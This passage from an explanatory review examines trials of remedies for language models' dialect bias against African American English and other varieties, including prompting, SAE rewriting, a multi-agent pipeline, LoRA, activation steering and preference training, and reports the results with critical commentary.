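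These tests ask the model to complete a description of a person, so they don't measure how well it answers that person. The result could matter a great deal if a landlord used it to screen tenants. But a model that links AAE with "lazy" may still solve an AAE speaker's maths problem correctly and explain it politely. A model can also answer badly without any prejudice against the speaker, as when Amazon's assistant misread questions without "is". To find out whether covert prejudice makes answers worse, researchers would have to measure both in the same models and check whether the more prejudiced models give AAE speakers more condescending or less accurate answers.

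## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to close the gap by adding instructions to the prompt, rewriting requests in SAE, and training models further on dialect text or on different preferences. Almost all of these trials measured accuracy, understanding or how dialectal the output was. Researchers did not ask users in any of them whether replies had become less condescending or less stereotyped. A remedy can narrow the gap by making answers to SAE requests worse, so its effect on those answers matters as much as its effect on answers to dialect requests.

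### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step. Lin and colleagues tested 12 models on ReDial with and without this instruction, and the gap between SAE and AAE narrowed in five and widened in seven. Average accuracy rose from about 57% to 60% in SAE and from about 50% to 53% in AAE, which left an average gap of about seven points. GPT-4o was unusual in that the instruction closed most of its gap and lowered its SAE accuracy by only 0.6 points.

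Zhou and colleagues tried prompts that dealt with dialect directly, using their exam questions in model-written AAE. In one prompt, they told the model to recognise the dialect and explain its answer clearly.

| Model and prompt | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, dialect recognition | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 |
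| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 66.2% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, dialect recognition | 65.7% | 61.4% | 4.3 |

About a fifth of the narrowing of the gap came from lower scores in SAE, and the rest came from higher scores in AAE. However, another model wrote the AAE text, so the prompt may have helped these models decode an imitation of AAE, and it might help less with text that speakers write.

They also tried prompting for readable explanations, which nearly halved the difference in reading level between answers to questions in the two varieties and hardly changed accuracy. It's unclear whether this was an improvement, because the answers to AAE questions had been easier to read without the prompt.

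### Rewriting the request in SAE

A system can also translate the user's message into SAE and answer the translation. Lin and colleagues did both steps in a single prompt by telling models to restate each question in SAE and then answer it. This instruction generally raised scores in both varieties, but the models still scored lower in AAE with it than in SAE without it. It also tended to make their responses longer, which costs more when users pay by the amount of text.

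Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, built a more elaborate version in which a language model plays two roles. The first uses a short description of the user's variety to translate the question. The second, prompted as a privacy expert, answers from a passage of the policy. The first then checks the answer against the original question and can send it back up to twice.

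The questions were about privacy policies (for example, whether an app sells its users' data), and Multi-VALUE had converted them into dialect. In the main test, the model had to decide whether a given sentence of the policy answered the question. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The dialect columns average the scores for the five varieties on which the models did worst: rural AAE, Jamaican, Aboriginal and Welsh English, and the dialect of south-west England.

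| Model | SAE, model alone | Dialects, model alone | SAE, two roles | Dialects, two roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.469 | 0.347 | 0.549 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.532 | 0.526 | 0.582 | 0.576 |

The gap shrank in the two models that had one, and SAE scores went up as well. But SAE questions need no translation, and GPT-4o mini still gained 0.21 on them, compared with 0.26 on the dialect questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as the expert role or the second look at the answer. (The paper's abstract advertises a rise from 0.394 to 0.601, which is the SAE result.)

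A simpler method, putting eight worked examples in the prompt without any rewriting, did nearly as well. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 0.605 in SAE and 0.557 in the dialects. When Klisura and colleagues added the two roles to the examples, scores sometimes fell. DeepSeek-R1's SAE score, for instance, dropped from 0.581 to 0.533.

#### Can rewriting lose the meaning?

A translator could misread the tenant's message, "I been paid the deposit", as "I was paid the deposit". If the answering model sees only the translation, it can't correct the mistake.

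Checking the answer against the original message should catch some of these errors. For GPT-4o mini without worked examples, the average score across all varieties was 0.53 after a single pass and 0.59 after checking. The check changed about 23% of the answers. Of those changes, 63% corrected a wrong answer and 24% made a right answer wrong.

Klisura and colleagues also compared the translations with the original SAE questions. The translations scored 80.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A translation can score high and still change the meaning, since "I was paid the deposit" and "I paid the deposit" differ by only one word. Reversing the changes that a program made by rule is also probably easier than interpreting what a speaker wrote.

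#### Does it treat the user's English as an error?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that translating the input erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias in place. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce dominant norms. The usual reply is that translation takes little compute and the user never has to see it.

The second half of that reply is stronger. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that Black users find it hurtful when AI corrects their English, but that evidence comes from writing tools, which show people the corrected text. A hidden translation doesn't have to be shown, and AAE speakers in the user studies tended to prefer written answers in SAE. The objection is harder to answer when the wording matters, as when someone asks for comments on a poem in AAE.

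The two-role system takes less computation than training a model, but it still has to run a model at least three times for each question, to translate, answer and check. It may not need to know which variety the user writes. The average score after checking was 0.589 when the prompt neither named nor described the variety, compared with 0.597 when it did.

### Further training on dialect text

Most work in 2023 aimed to make models better at understanding dialect in tasks such as sentence classification. Multi-VALUE used its own output as extra training data, but this can lower accuracy in SAE, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. According to Pan and colleagues, Liu and others trained small add-ons to map hundreds of grammatical structures to their SAE equivalents.

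#### How an add-on works

A common type of add-on is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model contains many large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. At each one, the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = Wx + BAx

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as before. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*, which takes much less memory than adjusting the whole model.

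*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested LoRA on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The training set paired about 7,000 AAE tweets with SAE versions written by Gemini. The researchers split both versions at the same point and trained the models to continue each beginning in its own variety. Before training, the models chose the AAE continuation of an AAE tweet 30% to 44% of the time. LoRA raised this by 6 to 12 points, and the share of SAE tweets that the models continued in SAE fell by at most two points.

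The paper's own method, activation steering, had a larger effect and needs no training. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on AAE and SAE versions of the same texts and averaged the differences. They then added a multiple of that average to four of the model's layers as it ran. This raised the rate at which the models chose AAE continuations by 18 to 24 points. Their choices on SAE tweets stayed within three points of the original, and their scores on general knowledge and maths tests stayed within 2.5 points. The exception was Phi-3, which became noticeably worse at predicting SAE text, with perplexity up by 19%.

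Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which were steered. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations and 35% of the unsteered ones as exaggerated. This is the closest any of these trials came to measuring caricature, but the models were continuing tweets rather than replying to users. Steering a model to continue text in AAE could be useful in a writing tool, but in an assistant it might produce the AAE replies that speakers in the user studies liked less.

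#### From classifying sentences to conversation

The same trial also tested models on labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label 74% of the time originally, 78% with LoRA and 86% with steering. This measure is closer to a test of understanding, but two matching labels can both be wrong.

A model can label a sentence correctly and still misinterpret it, because the label depends on only part of the meaning. "Sue be singing" is neutral whether the model interprets it as saying that Sue sings regularly or that she is singing now, and a model can detect that the tenant sounds unhappy while getting wrong who paid the deposit. To give useful advice, an assistant must also identify who paid, what the person wants and what to leave out of the reply. Training that improves labelling may improve none of these abilities.

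#### Costs on standard tests

*DiaLLM* continued pre-training three small models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties, then fine-tuned them on ordinary requests and answers. The table shows their scores before and after these two steps on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on VALUE, a version of GLUE with the questions converted into AAE.

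| Model | SAE, before → after | AAE, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4% → 64.0% | 56.1% → 65.6% | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% → 49.3% | 43.2% → 43.8% | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% → 50.8% | 52.8% → 43.7% | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap between scores in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE) narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen improved much in AAE. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its SAE score fell, and Gemma got much worse in both varieties.

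Some of the lost performance in Standard American English (SAE) may be recoverable. Qwen's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems in standard English, fell from 70.0% to 53.7% after the two steps. One form of preference training then raised it to 74.2%, though neither of the other two models recovered and improved as much.

### Changes to preference data

In the same project, the researchers also tried to train models to prefer dialect. They took good answers from a public collection, used Multi-VALUE to convert them into Australian, Indian or Northern British English, and marked each converted version as better than the SAE original. They first fine-tuned each model on the dialect answers, then used DPO to train it on these pairs.

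Direct preference optimization (DPO) changed scores on the Standard American English (SAE) tests by about two points at most. On the African American English (AAE) versions, scores fell by 2.5 to 5.9 points for Qwen and by 0.7 to 3.2 for Gemma, but rose by 1.0 to 2.7 for Llama. Teaching a model to write a dialect evidently doesn't ensure that it will understand dialect better, at least when the test is in another variety.

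*DiaLLM* also tested a reward based 80% on a classifier's estimate of how many dialect features a reply contained and 20% on two measures of whether the reply kept its meaning. GRPO, one of the methods that used this reward, produced the most features by the classifier's count, but native or near-native speakers didn't consistently find its replies more dialectal than those of the model before this step. One Northern British reply praised advice for helping "us" make decisions that "align with me core values". The reward can favour this kind of sentence because it counts features but doesn't measure whether a speaker would combine them.

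Such training could also make stereotyping worse. *DialectLLM* warns that the limited dialect data available is often exaggerated, and that models can learn stereotyped and offensive patterns from it. *DiaLLM*'s raters judged only how dialectal the replies were, so their ratings don't show whether stereotyping got worse.

All of these experiments changed which answers the training rewards, but not who compares them. Mire and colleagues report that crowdworkers typically do this. No published trial appears to have had speakers of AAE or Indian English compare the answers instead, and then tested whether the resulting assistant served those speakers better.

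### Stereotyping and condescension

Native speakers did rate both qualities when the Berkeley team told the model to imitate the sender, but the team didn't intend that instruction as a remedy, and it made the stereotyping worse.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a trial aimed at stereotyping. The study had models rate pairs of AAE and SAE tweets with the same intent on 12 traits, from 1 to 5, then fine-tuned a model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This changes how the model rates a piece of writing, which may not affect how it replies to the writer. A model could learn to score the tenant's message the same in AAE and SAE and still warn the tenant that official mail uses a lot of big words.
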